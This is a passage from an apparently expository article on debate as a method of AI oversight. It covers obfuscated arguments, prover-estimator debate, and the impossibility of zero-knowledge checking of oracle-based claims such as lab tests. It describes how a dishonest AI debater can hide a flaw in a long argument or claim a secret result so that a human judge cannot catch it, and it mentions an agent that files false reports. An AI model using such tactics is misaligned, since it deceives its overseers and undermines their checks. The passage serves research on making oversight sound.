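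For example, quick tests can show that a very large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime because it has no factor from 2 up to some number *X*, and none between *X* and its square root. At least one of these two claims about factors is false, but the honest debater may be unable to tell which, because that would mean narrowing down where a factor lies when nobody can find one.

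The dishonest debater doesn't have to know where the flaw is either. Suppose an analysis has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the error, and would have to check 950 for a 95% chance. An honest debater who can't find it can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a sound analysis of the same length, and the judge has no obvious way to tell the two cases apart.

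Comparing program states does not solve this, because it finds steps that the computer carried out wrongly, and in an obfuscated analysis the computer may have carried out every step correctly. The error may instead lie in an assumption, such as treating two groups of tasks as equally difficult. A related limit, raised by Bowman, is that his form of debate cannot establish the right answer if even the simplest argument for it is too complex for any human judge.

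The judge can sometimes test a debater's conclusion by experiment instead of checking the argument for it. If A argues in 1,000 steps that the agent will file false reports 10% of the time, the judge can run the agent 265 times and ignore the steps. The judge can't do this for predictions about events that have not happened yet, or about situations too dangerous to create.

Chiesa and colleagues mention prover-estimator debate, a 2025 protocol, as a response to the problem. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to find the false one. The prover then has to choose an estimate to dispute, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the prover does not know where the flaw is, it cannot reliably pick an estimate that is too low, so hiding the flaw from everybody no longer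 helps it.

The guarantee assumes stability, which roughly means that the true answer has an argument whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimated probabilities. An average over many measurements usually meets this condition, but a chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct does not. If the steps are independent and each is 99.99% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but at 99.9% per step it is only about 37% likely. The estimator would therefore have to distinguish 99.99% from 99.9% at every step. Many real analyses are long chains of this kind, so it is unclear how many of them the protocol could handle.

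### Checking a result while the evidence stays secret

To rerun an experiment, a judge usually has to see what went into it. But a company may want to prove that a drug candidate passed its safety tests without revealing the molecule, and a developer may want to keep its training data private. For ordinary computations, cryptographers have long had zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a judge that a claim is true and reveal nothing else. In October 2026, Chiesa and colleagues proved that this is not possible in general when the claim depends on an oracle, such as a laboratory test.

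The proof uses a large table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every test. The results are independent coin tosses, so nobody can predict them, and only about one molecule is likely to pass every test. Debater A claims to know one that does. The judge can run any test on a molecule, but only by submitting its structure.

A judge cannot check A's claim without learning the molecule's structure. A dishonest debater could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it had passed every test, and argue exactly as an honest debater would if it had. Unless the judge tests that molecule, it sees the same arguments and test results as it would if the claim were true, so a judge that accepts true claims would accept this false one too. The judge therefore has to test the molecule, and it cannot request the test without knowing the structure.

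The impossibility proof still works if the judge can take much longer than the original computation. It also rules out protocols that let the judge learn part of the secret, as long as the judge cannot recover a complete molecule that would pass.

The result extends to debate, where an opponent can save the judge a great deal of work but cannot make the evidence private. If both debaters know the molecule, either of them may be dishonest and can tell the judge. If only A knows it, the structure has to stay hidden from B and the judge together, since they could cooperate. But B and the judge together are equivalent to a single judge questioning A, which the proof already covers.

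The theorem shows that no method works for every computation of this kind, but some secret experiments may still be possible to check. Real test results are not independent coin tosses, and someone might be able to run a particular test without revealing the molecule.

Chiesa and colleagues also describe a solution in which the laboratory digitally signs each result. A can then use an ordinary zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a complete set of signed results and that the agreed analysis accepts them. The judge can check this proof quickly without running any tests or seeing the molecule. The method needs no honest opponent, so it can be used instead of debate or alongside it.

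It requires trust in the laboratory, which sees every molecule and must sign only genuine results and keep its signing key safe. Signatures also don't reveal undisclosed trials. To expose those, the laboratory could number each molecule's tests and sign each number with its result, and the agreed analysis could require every numbered test. This precaution is more important when the records are secret, because B cannot search them.
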